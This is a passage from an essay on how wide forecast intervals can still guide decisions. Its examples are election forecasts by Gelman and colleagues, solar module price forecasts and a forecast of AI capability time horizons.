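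When outcomes are scarce, forecasters can check whether what their intervals imply is plausible. Gelman and colleagues did this during the 2020 campaign. Their model for The Economist at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which they thought was too high. They looked for the cause, found bugs, and raised the correlation between states, which lowered the figure to 98%. They also thought FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's vote share in Florida, 42% to 60%, was too wide. They attributed this to state errors that were too weakly correlated. Such errors cancel in the national total, so a modeler has to make them too large in each state to get a reasonable national interval. These checks depend on the forecaster's judgment, but they can reveal a mistake before the outcome is known.

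Some possibilities stay outside every version of the model. For elections, Gelman and colleagues mention a candidate's death and the loss or rejection of many ballots. *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023) also mentions data that are hard to include, such as new-voter registrations, and recommends being open about the omission. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can likewise state that the forecast assumes, for example, no war over chip supplies and no legal limit on training.

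### Decisions a wide interval can inform

One objection is that a factor of 16 or 24 either way is too vague to use. Princeton Election Consortium's *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* makes this complaint about a model of House of Representatives elections, whose uncertainties were so large that it conveyed little about the result, but also says that a good prediction should convey what we don't know. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) goes further, saying that election forecasts are valuable mainly for how they portray uncertainty and the stability of the race.

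The objection holds for some uses. For example, eight data points are too few to justify signing a contract that pays off only if AI reaches a particular time horizon in a particular quarter. But many decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below some level, and the width of the interval can change the answer.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if time horizons grow at least 128-fold in two years. It is worth buying if the chance of such growth is above 5%. The regression and the random walk have the same central forecast, 16-fold growth, which is three doublings below the dangerous level. The chance of reaching that level is about 1% under the regression interval, with a factor of 5 either way, which suggests not buying the safeguard. Under the random walk it is 8%, which suggests buying it.

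In an election example from Gelman and colleagues, Biden needed about 51.7% of the vote to carry the Electoral College. A forecast of 54% with a standard deviation of 2 points implies an 87.5% chance of winning. Raising the standard deviation to 3 points lowers that chance to 77%. A bet on Biden that is fair at 80% would be worth taking under the first forecast but not the second.

A wide interval can also rule out enough outcomes to settle a question. With all the layers in the table, two-year growth ranges from about 2-fold to about 500-fold. An organization that tests AI can't tell from this how long its future tasks should be. But if today's best model has already reached the limit of the test, even 2-fold growth would make the test too short, so the organization should start building a longer one now.

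A forecast with wide intervals can also help an investor compare options. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes up to 2013 and found about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They then imagined a competing technology that cost a third as much as solar but was not getting cheaper. Solar would have an even chance of undercutting it after about 11 years, however noisy the competitor's price was.

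A forecaster can also use the interval's width to judge how much waiting for more data would help. In the AI example, four more models would arrive in a little under 14 months. Forecasting the same final date from all twelve would narrow the regression interval from a factor of 5.2 to 2.6, and the random-walk interval from a factor of 24 to 4.5. A company that can postpone an expensive commitment until then could use the narrower interval, but one that needs two years to prepare has to act on the wider one.
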